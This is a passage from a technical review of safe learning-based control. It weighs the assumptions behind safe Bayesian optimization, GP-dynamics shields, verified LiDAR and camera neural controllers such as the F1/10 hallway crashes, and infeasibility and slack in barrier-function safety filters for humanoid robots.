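A high limit on the norm protects against violations but can stop the search. With a limit of twice the true value, more than two thirds of the runs never started because no new setting was provably safe. Even with the correct value, this happened in 30% of runs.

The deeper problem is that nobody knows how large a bound on the norm must be to count as generous. Mathematicians can express the norm in several ways. For many kernels, it is a weighted total of the function's frequencies, with more weight on high frequencies. Other formulas approach the norm through the function's exact values at more and more points, but numerical methods based on them give lower limits, and a safety guarantee requires an upper limit. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these results and found no way to derive an upper limit from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial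 cases. An engineer may know that a motor is smooth and sluggish but not whether its norm is nearer 10 or 1,000.

The norm also depends on the kernel, which may be wrong. In one test, the researchers assumed that the functions varied over distances four times as long as they really did, and SafeOpt recorded violations even though it used the theoretical formula for β.

### A limit on slope

The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), does not use the Gaussian process for safety at all. It assumes a Lipschitz bound L, which is a limit on how steeply the function can rise or fall, and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a trial at setting x gives a score of y, LoSBO accepts another setting x′ as safe when

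y − E − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ threshold.

Suppose a trial scores 7, the threshold is 5, the noise is at most E = 0.2 and the score changes by at most L = 2 per unit of distance. Every setting within (7 − 0.2 − 5)/2 = 0.9 units is safe. The engineer uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next, so the choice of β doesn't affect safety. If L and E are correct, the guarantee allows no failures.

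In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance. The researchers computed L from the true function and added 10%, so the assumption was certain to hold. An engineer may not be able to find a suitable L for a real machine. No theorem shows that LoSBO will explore well, either, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would get stuck on some unusual functions.

E is set to twice the true noise limit to prevent false alarms, in which noise makes a safe setting look like a violation. For example, a setting with a true score of 5.1 is safe, but with noise of up to 0.2 the instruments may record an unsafe 4.9.

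A function's slope has a physical meaning that its norm lacks. In the follow-up on control, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving a limit on the slope from physics or detailed simulations. Estimating that limit from trials on the machine doesn't solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe.

The slope can also be extremely steep at the boundary between stable and unstable settings. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the deviation dies out, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, a deviation that started at 1 is practically zero in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. Since the two settings differ by 0.0002, the slope between them averages about 100 million.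 With a correct limit on the slope, LoSBO could hardly move away from settings it had already tested. If each trial lasts only 100 steps, the average slope is about 100, so keeping trials short may make the limit manageable.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm but estimate its limit during the run. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, up to noise, and computes the norm of each. It then discards some of the largest norms (nearly 80 at most, with their settings) and uses the largest remaining one as the limit. A neural network can raise this limit, but the proof doesn't rely on the network. As measurements accumulate, the random functions can differ less from the true one, and the limit usually becomes tighter.

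Their theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the limit is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. The band itself holds with a probability of at least 99% if the limit is correct. Together, these give a probability of at least

0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%

that the entire run is safe. A user can ask for a higher probability, but the algorithm then discards fewer of the large norms and explores more cautiously.

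PACSBO (2024), an earlier algorithm by three of the same researchers, also estimated the norm. Its theorem covered only the estimate, not the safety of the resulting trials, and assumed that the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues criticize this assumption because it is unclear which functions satisfy it.

The 2025 theorem instead assumes that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A robot has one fixed performance function, which did not come from the procedure that generates the random functions. By choosing that procedure, the programmer makes an assumption about what kinds of function the robot might have.

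In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimated limit was too low twice, well within the permitted 10%. But the researchers built these functions from random bumps, much as the algorithm builds its own, so the assumption was close to true.

The simulated robot experiments are harder tests because no one designed their performance functions to suit the theorem. The algorithm adjusted trained policies in six simulated tasks after the researchers changed the conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar landing. It had no violations, whereas SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm had frequent violations, including crashed landers. On real hardware, the algorithm tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a pendulum on a rotating arm, and every trial over 30 rounds was safe. Even if these trials had been independent, this record would be consistent with a violation rate of up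 to about 10%.

### A shield that learns the dynamics

Unlike SafeOpt and its successors, which evaluate an entire trial by its score, a shield has to evaluate individual actions, so it must predict how the machine will move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that learns to make these predictions from data. It uses one Gaussian process for each state variable to predict how much that variable will change in one step.

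Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the policy acted once and a simple backup controller then took over, by default for 20 steps. For each step it computes an ellipsoid of likely states. The policy may act if every ellipsoid lies within the safe set and the last one lies within the backup controller's control invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

At the end of training, the shielded policies had a safety probability of 1.000 in all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five training runs. The theorem's lower bounds for these tasks ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. CPO achieved between 0.90 and 1.00, and PPO-Lagrangian anything from 0 to 1. (Most of the bounds correspond to a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, although the caption of the results table gives 1 in 100,000.)

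The perfect scores exclude the early part of training. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the shield allowed temporary violations while the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated, so their error bars did not yet match their real errors. The paper shows these violations as dips in the learning curves but does not count them. They don't contradict the theorem, which assumes calibrated models. But a robot most needs protection early in training, when it has learned the least, and the published algorithm doesn't check whether the models are calibrated yet.

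The theorem also assumes that a backup controller and its control invariant set are already available. In the appendix to the full version, Goodall and Belardinelli say they derived the backup controllers from the simulators' own equations. So although the Gaussian processes were not given the dynamics, the people who designed the backup controllers knew them. For a machine whose equations really are unknown, that part of the method would be missing.

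The hardest task was a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 11 measured variables. The researchers could not prove a control invariant set for the hopper, so they enlarged a candidate set step by step and tested each size with 256 simulated runs. The resulting set was so small that the shield intervened at every step, and the learned policy never acted. The hopper earned 1,000 points for staying upright for 1,000 steps, but its perfect safety record is evidence only about the backup controller, not about whether the shield can supervise a policy.

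### Predicting several steps ahead

The shield makes another approximation when it predicts future states. A Gaussian process gives a bell-shaped distribution for the next state if the current state is known exactly. To predict the step after that, the shield has to put an uncertain state through a curved function, and the result is generally no longer bell-shaped. At each such step, the shield replaces the result with a bell-shaped distribution that has the same mean and spread. The theorem assumes that the discarded detail, such as lopsidedness, is negligible.

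Goodall and Belardinelli drew 5,000 approximate samples for each predicted step and applied two standard tests for a normal distribution. On the first obstacle-avoidance task, the samples failed at least one test at 13 of 21 steps, including every step from the 12th on. On the other three obstacle tasks, which they report together, the samples failed at 13 of 20 steps, including all of the last ten. In the remaining tasks, most of the steps they list passed.

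They consider the deviations mostly negligible and suggest that the sampling method may have caused some of them. A test with 5,000 samples can indeed detect deviations too small to matter, but the shield relies on the extreme tail of the distribution, and an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear on average once in every two such tests. The tests therefore cannot show that the tail is accurate. Checking it directly would take about 46,000 samples without a single failure, which is the computation the approximation was meant to avoid.

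The ellipsoids may also be smaller than the stated probability requires. By default they extend 3.82 standard deviations from the mean, which the appendix equates with a probability of 0.9999. That is about right for a single variable, but for a normal distribution over four variables, as in the cart-pole and obstacle tasks, about 0.56% of the probability lies outside such an ellipsoid. The chance of crossing any one straight boundary at a given step is still below 0.01%, but these chances add up over several boundaries and 20 predicted steps.

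### Data can refute an assumption but not confirm it

A norm limit, a slope limit and a calibrated Gaussian process are all assumptions about how far the machine's behaviour in untested states can differ from its behaviour in tested ones. Without such an assumption, data cannot replace a known model, because any finite set of measurements is compatible with both safe and unsafe behaviour in untested states.

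Measurements can show that an assumption of this kind is false, but no number of them can prove that it is true. If the slope is at most 2 and the noise at most 0.2, the measured scores of two settings that are 0.5 apart can differ by at most 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. A measured difference of 2 therefore proves that at least one of the limits is too low. Similarly, if there is no noise, the true function's norm is at least that of the smallest-norm function in the space that fits the data, so sufficiently irregular measurements can show that an assumed limit on the norm is too low.

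A program could run such checks after every trial and stop when a check fails, much like the monitors that compare a machine with its model. This works if the function becomes steeper gradually. If it steepens abruptly, all the safe trials may show only a shallow slope, and the first measurement to reveal the true slope may come from an unsafe trial. The limit on steepness therefore has to come from something other than the trials it is meant to protect, such as the physics of the machine or tests on an expendable copy.

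## Why did verified neural controllers crash a real car?

Most of the filters described so far acted on a measured state, such as a quadrotor's height and speed. A network that steers from raw sensor data is harder to verify, because the proof also needs a model that predicts the sensor's readings in every state the machine can reach. An error in that sensor model can lead to a crash, just as an error in the equations of motion can.

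In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified seven neural controllers for a model of a hallway, then tested them on the F1/10, a real racing car one tenth of full size, in a hallway with the same dimensions. With the hallway's reflective surfaces exposed, the car hit a wall in 23 of 70 runs.

### The car and the proof

The networks received data only from a LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser rays and measures the distance to the first obstacle each ray meets. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the 12 networks tested on the car used only 21, spread over 230 degrees. Ten times a second, each network turned these 21 distances into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. The throttle stayed constant.

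The researchers described the car's motion with a bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. With the constants they measured, it reads

dx/dt = v·cos θ, dy/dt = v·sin θ,

dv/dt = 1.633·(2.4 − v), dθ/dt = v·tan(δ)/0.45,

where x and y give the position in metres, v is the speed, θ the heading and δ the steering angle. The speed approaches 2.4 m/s. At that speed and with full steering, the car turns by about 82 degrees a second, so a right-angled corner takes at least 1.1 seconds, or 11 decisions. The car moves 24 cm between decisions in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. The model leaves out sideways slip, which made no significant difference to its predictions at low speed.

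The sensor model is purely geometric. If a wall is d metres away and a ray points φ degrees away from the shortest line to it, the reading is d/cos φ, up to a maximum of 5 metres. This is difficult for a verifier because a small uncertainty about the car's heading can become a large uncertainty about the reading. When the car is 0.75 metres from a wall, a ray at 80 degrees gives a reading of 4.32 metres and a ray at 81 degrees gives 4.79 metres, a difference of almost half a metre. Near a corner, a ray may also hit any of several walls depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier has to analyse each case separately.

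Ivanov and colleagues trained the 12 networks in simulation with this model. They trained six with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and six with TD3, a later variant designed for more stable training. The reward was 10 for each step without a crash and −100 for a crash. They also added a small penalty for sharp steering on the straights, because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to round the first corner and get about halfway down the next hallway. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the first hallway. The verifier Verisig rewrote each network as a system of differential equations and combined it with the models of the car and the sensor. Another program, Flow*, then enclosed all reachable states in polynomials with error intervals.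 To keep those intervals small, the researchers split the starting range into 40 slices of 0.5 cm and tried thinner slices where those failed.

Verisig proved that seven of the 12 networks meet the specification. For four others, the researchers stopped the computation after 10 hours on slices of 0.1 cm and recorded "did not finish". For the last one, the verification software crashed. These five outcomes don't show that the controllers are unsafe.

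Verisig was already near the limit of what it could verify. For a network with 41 rays, it completed 98 of 100 slices, and the other two were still running after 24 hours. With 61 rays, it finished no proofs. The neural network took only about 10% of the computing time, and the models of the car and its surroundings took the rest. Ivanov and colleagues single out the sensor model as especially difficult.

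### In the real hallway

Each of the 12 controllers drove the real car ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway left as it was. The researchers counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The safety requirement they had proved was stricter, since it also ruled out coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. The number of violations may therefore be higher than the number of crashes.

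| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five others | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| DDPG, verified (two) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, others (four) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (five) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, other (one) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the covered hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%. The similar rates are evidence that the model was fairly accurate under these conditions, but not that a proof made a controller safer. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance there.

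The sample is also too small to measure a moderate benefit from verification. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would range from about 9 percentage points in favour of the unverified controllers to 12 points in favour of the verified ones. The real uncertainty is larger because each network drove ten of the runs, so the runs were not independent.

In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers did better overall, at 67% against 58%, but not when compared only with unverified controllers trained with the same algorithm. The TD3 controllers were safe in nine of ten runs whether verified or not, and five of the seven verified controllers were TD3. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones did much worse, but there were only two of them, too few to suggest that verification does harm. These results show how easily an effect of the training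 algorithm can be mistaken for an effect of verification.

How hard a network was to verify may have been a better predictor of its safety on the car than whether the proof succeeded. Verisig verified five networks with slices of 0.5 cm, and each was safe in nine of its ten uncovered runs. Two other networks needed slices of 0.2 cm. One was safe in none of its ten runs and the other in two. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that needing thin slices is a sign that a network is sensitive to small changes in its input. However, all five of the easier networks were trained with TD3 and both of the harder ones with DDPG, so the experiment can't separate sensitivity from other effects of the training algorithm.

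### Walls that look like open space

A LiDAR uses returning light to measure distance. When a ray hits a shiny surface at an angle, the light can bounce away from the sensor. The sensor then gives the same reading as if the ray had met no obstacle, so a wall 1 metre away looks like at least 5 metres of open space.

The sensor model assumed that every ray gives the correct distance to the nearest wall within range. The proof covered the network's response to all such scans, but not to a scan with missing rays.

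Evidence for this cause comes from both the real car and the simulator. Covering the reflective surfaces cut crashes from 44 to 11 in 120 runs with the same car and networks. In the simulator, Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays at random around the corner, in a pattern similar to one they had recorded before a real crash, and the simulated cars began to crash too.

| Controller | Safe in simulation, five rays missing | Safe on the real car, surfaces uncovered |
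|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The percentages differ, but the two DDPG controllers did worse than the two TD3 controllers in both tests. Few recorded violations have such a well-supported explanation. Removing the suspected cause prevented most of the crashes, and adding it to a simulator without other faults reproduced them. The explanation is less certain for the 11 crashes in the covered hallway. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these to LiDAR faults they could not eliminate and show one such scan, but they report no test that rules out other causes.

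Missing rays also affected some networks more than others. Uncovering the reflective surfaces raised the number of crashes from 6 to 38 in 60 runs for the DDPG controllers, but only from 5 to 6 for the TD3 controllers. The reflections violated the proof's assumption for every network, but whether the car crashed depended largely on how the network responded to the bad data.

*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) divides the differences between simulated and real racing into three layers. The physical layer includes tyres, friction and motors, the cyber layer covers sensing and estimation, and the execution layer covers computing time and scheduling. Under this division, most of the F1/10 crashes came from the cyber layer. Maghsoumi and Fallah argue that failures rarely originate in a single layer, because errors and delays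 amplify each other at high speed. The F1/10 drove at no more than 2.4 m/s, well below its top speed of about 18 m/s, which may be why most of its crashes came from one layer.

They also describe a "performance flip", in which the controller that ranks highest in simulation does worse than its rivals on real hardware. Something similar happened with two DDPG networks of the same size. The one that Verisig verified crashed in all ten uncovered runs, while the one it could not verify was safe in eight.

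### Putting the faults into the sensor model

One could try to repair the proof by letting any five of the 21 rays read 5 metres. The verifier would then have to cover 20,349 possible combinations of missing rays at each decision. The network would also have to be safe for all of them, and Ivanov and colleagues could not train one that was robust to such faults. If all 21 rays could fail at once, the scan would contain no information about the walls, and no network could steer by it. A useful sensor model must therefore limit which faults can occur, and that limit must hold in the real hallway.

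Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, learned such a limit from recordings of 115 of the real runs. The recordings contained only LiDAR scans, so they first estimated the car's position and heading for each scan. They then compared the scan with the ideal scan that the geometric model predicts for that position, and labelled a ray as faulty if the two readings differed by more than a threshold. Finally, they trained a network to predict which rays would fail, given the position, heading and ideal scan. The noise model sets those rays to the maximum range.

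They chose a network that classifies rays as "faulty" or "not faulty" because an ordinary neural network's output changes continuously with its input. If a network produced the readings directly, its output would pass through every value between one metre and five as a ray began to fail, and the verifier would have to account for these readings even though the real sensor never gives them.

The car also received a "denoiser", a small network trained to turn a faulty scan back into an ideal one before the controller uses it. With it, Waite and colleagues verified one of the TD3 controllers for the first right-hand turn under the learned noise, again from a 20 cm range of starting positions. They had to divide this range into 8,236 intervals, which took about three hours each on average and would take about 2.8 years if run one after another. The original proof for the same controller needed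 40 intervals and about 90 hours, though on a different computer.

The new proof assumes that rays fail as the noise model predicts, rather than that none fail. That model was right about every ray in 87% of the recorded scans. A 7-second run contains 70 scans, so on average the model would be wrong about at least one ray in roughly nine of them. Larger noise models reached 98% and 100%, but the researchers had to choose one small enough for Verisig to handle.

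Many of these errors may be harmless, so Waite and colleagues also compared crash rates. For most controllers, the simulated rates were similar to those on the real car. But one DDPG controller was safe in 88% of the simulated runs and only 40% of the real ones. The researchers trained the noise model on all 115 runs, so they had no separate recordings to test it on. They left testing the verified system on a real car to future work.

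The controller they verified was also one of the better ones. Before it had a denoiser, it had already been safe in nine of ten runs in the uncovered hallway. A proof for one of the DDPG controllers that nearly always crashed there would have been a stronger demonstration. (Waite and colleagues state that all 12 controllers had passed the original verification, but the 2019 results list completed proofs for only seven.)

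### Longer tracks and measured errors

Later work extended the proofs to longer journeys by dividing the track into segments. In 2021 Ivanov and other colleagues verified a simulated F1/10 controller for any track built from five types of segment. Such a proof shows that a car that enters a segment in a certain set of states will leave it in a set from which the next segment's proof can start. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also treats the segments separately, but gives the car an oracle that always detects the current segment. A real car would have to identify the segment from its sensors, so the oracle is another assumption about sensing.

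Another approach bounds the error of the component that interprets the sensor data, instead of modelling the sensor. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a simulated F1/10 car with 21 rays. A neural network and a filter estimate how far the car is from its intended path, and the proof needs only a bound on the error of that estimate. A simple rule then uses the estimate to steer fully left or fully right.

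The bound comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs few assumptions. Suppose we record 999 trajectories and note the largest estimation error in each. The largest error in a new trajectory then has at least a 95% chance of being no greater than the 950th smallest of these errors, provided that the new trajectory comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Errors were largest near the corner, so Geng and colleagues divided the track into regions and calculated a separate bound for each. This kept the large errors near the corner from raising the bounds for the straights.

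With the best choices of regions, the verification proved with 95% confidence that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls for 5 seconds. The computations took about 150 to 230 hours. The guarantee is probabilistic, so one crash in 20 runs would not contradict it. A bound based on data from a hallway with covered surfaces would also not apply once the covers were removed.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests run-time monitors against the original fault, using the simulated car with three or five LiDAR rays missing.

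### From LiDAR to cameras

A camera is harder to model than a LiDAR because no simple formula predicts an image from the car's position. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies handle camera images directly. Those that do usually train a neural network to generate the image for each state, then verify the controller together with that network.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) verifies controllers that act on images of 96 by 96 pixels. Its artificial camera produces exactly one image for each state, which keeps the computed sets small but leaves out changes in lighting or weather. The camera is trained to match the original images and to make the controller choose the same action as it would with those images. The resulting trajectories differed from those with the original camera by less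 than 1% of the range of states in three of four simulated tasks, and by about 4% in the fourth, a braking car.

The proofs covered 20 time steps, which is 0.4 seconds for a cart balancing a pole and 2 seconds for the braking car. For the cart, the method left 8% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds of computing time.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports the largest result so far. A simulated car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. It estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image and makes 20 decisions a second for up to 11.9 seconds. The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For the grayscale version of the task, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had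 left 3,868 cells undecided. The new analysis took 1,043 hours on an Nvidia H100 AI processor.

An image of this size has 1,024 pixels, close to the 1,081 rays in the full LiDAR scan that was far out of reach in 2019. This is progress, but on an easier problem. The braking car moves in a straight line, so its state is only a distance and a speed, while the F1/10 also has to steer round a corner.

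For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues built an artificial camera with adjustable inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. This lets a proof cover a stated range of conditions, whereas earlier artificial cameras varied their images with random numbers that had no physical meaning. The analysis settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours. The researchers had not yet analyzed most of the rest and estimate that a complete analysis would take about 3,600 hours.

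All these results are about the artificial camera. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the artificial camera in the fully settled grayscale task scored only 0.45 against the simulator's own images, and the newer camera for the colour task scored 0.82. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their artificial camera to the one it replaces. They also used only simulated images, so the proof would not cover glare from a low sun if the simulator never produced it, just as the F1/10 proof did not cover reflections.

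A more accurate perception network can also be harder to verify. The colour task originally came with a large network that estimates distances with an average error of 0.17 metres. In about 10 hours of computing, the researchers could verify only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for a smaller network of a simpler design. They used the smaller network for their main result, although its average error is 0.38 metres.

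## What happens when the filter has no safe action or acts too late?

A filter with an accurate model and perfect sensors can still reach a state where no input satisfies all its constraints. Its optimization problem is then infeasible, and the solver returns no answer. The machine still needs a command, so the programmer has to decide in advance what the filter does in that case.

### Two obstacles and a speed limit

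A robot drives along a narrow aisle at a velocity u of up to 1 m/s in either direction. A parked trolley blocks the aisle ahead, and a forklift approaches from behind at 0.5 m/s. Let h₁ be the robot's distance to the trolley and h₂ its distance to the forklift, both in metres and both counted from the required minimum. With γ(h) = h, the two barrier conditions are

u ≤ h₁ and u ≥ 0.5 − h₂.

The robot can meet either condition alone. It can stop in front of the trolley, and it never needs more than 0.5 m/s to stay ahead of the forklift. It can meet both only if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5. When both distances are 0.2 m, the robot must drive at no more than 0.2 m/s and at least 0.3 m/s, which is impossible. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) likewise warns that testing several quadratic barrier functions separately does not establish that a filter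 can satisfy them together.

The mistake was to enter the aisle, because the forklift then shrinks the total free space by 0.5 m every second, whatever the robot does. If the two distances add up to 2 m at first, the problem becomes infeasible after three seconds, and a violation follows within another second.

If the forklift moves faster, at 1.5 m/s, the second condition becomes u ≥ 1.5 − h₂. Once h₂ is below 0.5 m, the robot would have to exceed its top speed to meet this condition, so h₂ is not a valid barrier function for this robot, even without the trolley.

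### When a safe action exists but the filter misses it

*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) calls a case like the aisle inherent infeasibility, because no controller could prevent the collision. It contrasts this with a robot whose wrist is between two parallel shelves and too close to both. The filter requires the wrist to move away from each shelf at a minimum speed, but it cannot move away from both at once. The arm could still slide out parallel to the shelves, but the constraints rule that out. A filter can also require more speed than the arm's pose allows, since a bent arm may be unable to pull the hand back as fast as a stretched one.

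*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) advises engineers to find out whether any safe action exists before they adjust the barrier condition. The car driving at a wall shows why. For machines controlled through their acceleration, a common condition limits the acceleration to

κ²d − 2κv,

where d is the distance, v the speed and κ a constant that the engineer chooses. The car's brakes can manage 5 m/s². At 12 metres and 10 m/s, a filter with κ = 1 demands braking at 8 m/s², so its problem is infeasible, although full braking would stop the car after 10 metres. At 9 metres the car can no longer stop. Yet with κ = 0.2 the filter demands only 3.6 m/s², the solver reports success, and the car hits the wall. The theorem behind the condition does not cover that starting state, but nothing in the solver's output reveals this. An engineer who lowers κ until the error messages stop may only have hidden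 the danger.

### Slack variables

Many filters avoid infeasibility with slack variables, which let the solver break a constraint by some amount in return for a penalty. In the aisle, the conditions become u ≤ h₁ + s₁ and u ≥ 0.5 − h₂ − s₂, with s₁ and s₂ at least zero. If the policy proposes full speed towards the trolley, the filter minimizes

(u − 1)² + w·(s₁² + s₂²),

where w is the weight of the penalty. With both distances at 0.2 m, a weight of 100 gives a velocity of 0.25 m/s, halfway between the two conflicting limits. A weight of 1 gives 0.6 m/s, three times what the trolley's constraint allows. There is now always a solution, but its safety depends on a number that the theorem doesn't mention.

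At 0.25 m/s, the robot misses both barrier conditions by 0.05. Neither distance has fallen below the minimum yet, so the specification still holds, but the proof no longer rules out a violation. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states that slack guarantees a solution without ensuring that the resulting input is safe. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) call the guarantees of their own relaxed problem "soft" in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*. If a paper proves a theorem without slack but uses slack in its experiments, the theorem applies only while the slack is zero. Readers need a log of the slack values to know when that was.

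A weaker theorem is possible if the slack has a proven limit. With γ(h) = c·h and slack of at most δ, h cannot fall below −δ/c. For c = 1 per second and δ = 0.05 m/s, the robot can come at most 5 cm too close. Adding 5 cm to the required distance therefore restores the original minimum, provided the limit on the slack still holds with the larger distance. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) proves such a limit for robots that avoid each other. It also points out that a heavier penalty cannot eliminate the slack, because the robots have limited braking.

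Some infeasible problems have causes outside the model. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) reports them when uncrewed boats start too close together or when wind and currents push the boats towards each other. Its filter adds slack only to the constraints that cause the conflict.

### Violations in crowded humanoid tasks

Humanoids face this problem constantly because each body part needs its own constraint for each obstacle. In *SPARK*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a CBF filter and four alternatives on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. A conventional controller, not a learned policy, moved the robot's hands towards targets among 10 or 50 floating spheres. In half of the tasks, the robot could also move its base.

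The safety score in the table averages exp(−Δ²/0.0002) over all steps, where Δ is the depth of the violation in metres. A run without violations scores 1, and a run that stays 1 cm in violation throughout scores 0.61. In a separate test, a run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal within 200 steps without a collision. The constant c sets how fast the filter must push the robot back out after a violation.

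| Robot and obstacles | Success rate with CBF | Safety score with CBF | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving base, 10 static | 1.00 | 0.98 | 80 |
| Moving base, 50 static | 0.93 | 0.96 | 100 |
| Moving base, 10 moving | 0.88 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Moving base, 50 moving | 0.85 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Fixed base, 10 static | 1.00 | 0.87 | 20 |
| Fixed base, 50 static | 0.70 | 0.86 | 6 |
| Fixed base, 10 moving | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
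| Fixed base, 50 moving | 0.48 | 0.25 | 1 |

At a success rate of 0.48, 52% of the runs failed, but some of those failures were timeouts rather than collisions. The low safety scores still indicate frequent or deep violations. A score of 0.25 corresponds to a constant violation of about 1.7 cm, or to much deeper violations in three quarters of the steps.

Infeasibility is probably not the main reason for the lowest scores. With a moving base, the robot scored far better among 50 moving obstacles than among 10, and the obvious difference is that c was 100 with 50 obstacles and 3 with 10. Sun and colleagues chose c separately for each task to balance safety against efficiency. A related filter, which applies the same condition only once the robot is at or beyond the boundary, scored 0.94 among the 10 moving obstacles with c = 200. The benchmark also cannot separate inevitable collisions from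 those a better filter would have avoided, and its filters assume that the motors reach any commanded velocity at once.

Chen and colleagues, from the same institute, compared three responses to an infeasible problem. Their largest tasks had 950 pairs of body part and obstacle to keep apart, plus 29 pairs of body parts. The simplest filter passed the proposed command through unchanged, so the robot had no protection in exactly those cases. The second used ordinary slack. The third, the projected safe set algorithm, first finds the smallest slack that makes the problem solvable, ignoring the task, and only then picks the input closest to the proposed one. In the aisle example, it would set both slacks to 0.05 and drive at 0.25 m/s, whatever speed the policy proposed.

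The projected algorithm broke its constraints the least. Ordinary slack could match it, but only after the researchers had tried 54 weights on each task. The simplest filter did worst, even though in many tasks its problem was feasible more often than the other two methods' problems. The simulated obstacles did not physically block the robot, so its arms passed through them into empty space, where few constraints applied. A high feasibility rate can therefore be a side effect of collisions.

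Chen and colleagues report these results as charts of scores rather than counts of collisions, and concede that no guarantee holds once the filter relaxes a constraint. They also tried the algorithm on a real G1 that an operator steered into a cabinet. The algorithm blocked several risky movements but had to relax some constraints to do so.

Another option is to limit harm when the filter can't avoid it. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that, when it finds no safe action, approximates the action with the smallest predicted peak harm. According to the paper, the filter has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

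### A policy that pushes against its filter

A filter's proof holds for any policy, but once the filter uses slack, safety depends on the policy too. A policy that keeps steering into the constraints will make the filter relax them more often.

*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten et al., 2026) studies two learned policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, that make a humanoid copy a reference motion. If the motion passes through an obstacle, the filter stops the hand. The policy responds to the growing tracking error by pushing forward again, and the robot starts to oscillate. In one test on a real G1, where the reference motion reached into a ball, an operator had to stop the robot in five of ten trials with the baseline policy.

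The researchers then trained the policies with the filter on, gave them information about the most critical constraint, and penalized them for causing corrections or slack. The retrained TWIST2 policy completed all ten hardware trials, while the baseline had to be stopped five times. If both versions were equally likely to need a stop, all five would fall on the baseline only about 1.6% of the time. In simulation, the full method cut the time spent in violation by 91% for TWIST2 but only 21% for SONIC, compared with training that only had the filter on. Mohnot and colleagues do not claim an unconditional guarantee, because slack, model error and the hold between decisions can still cause violations.

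### An arm that lags behind its command

Even when the filter finds a safe command, the machine may not follow it exactly. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the most detailed record of this. A human operator with a virtual-reality headset steered the arms of a real G1, and the researchers trained no policy for the task, so the experiment is evidence about the filter and the hardware, not about a learned controller.

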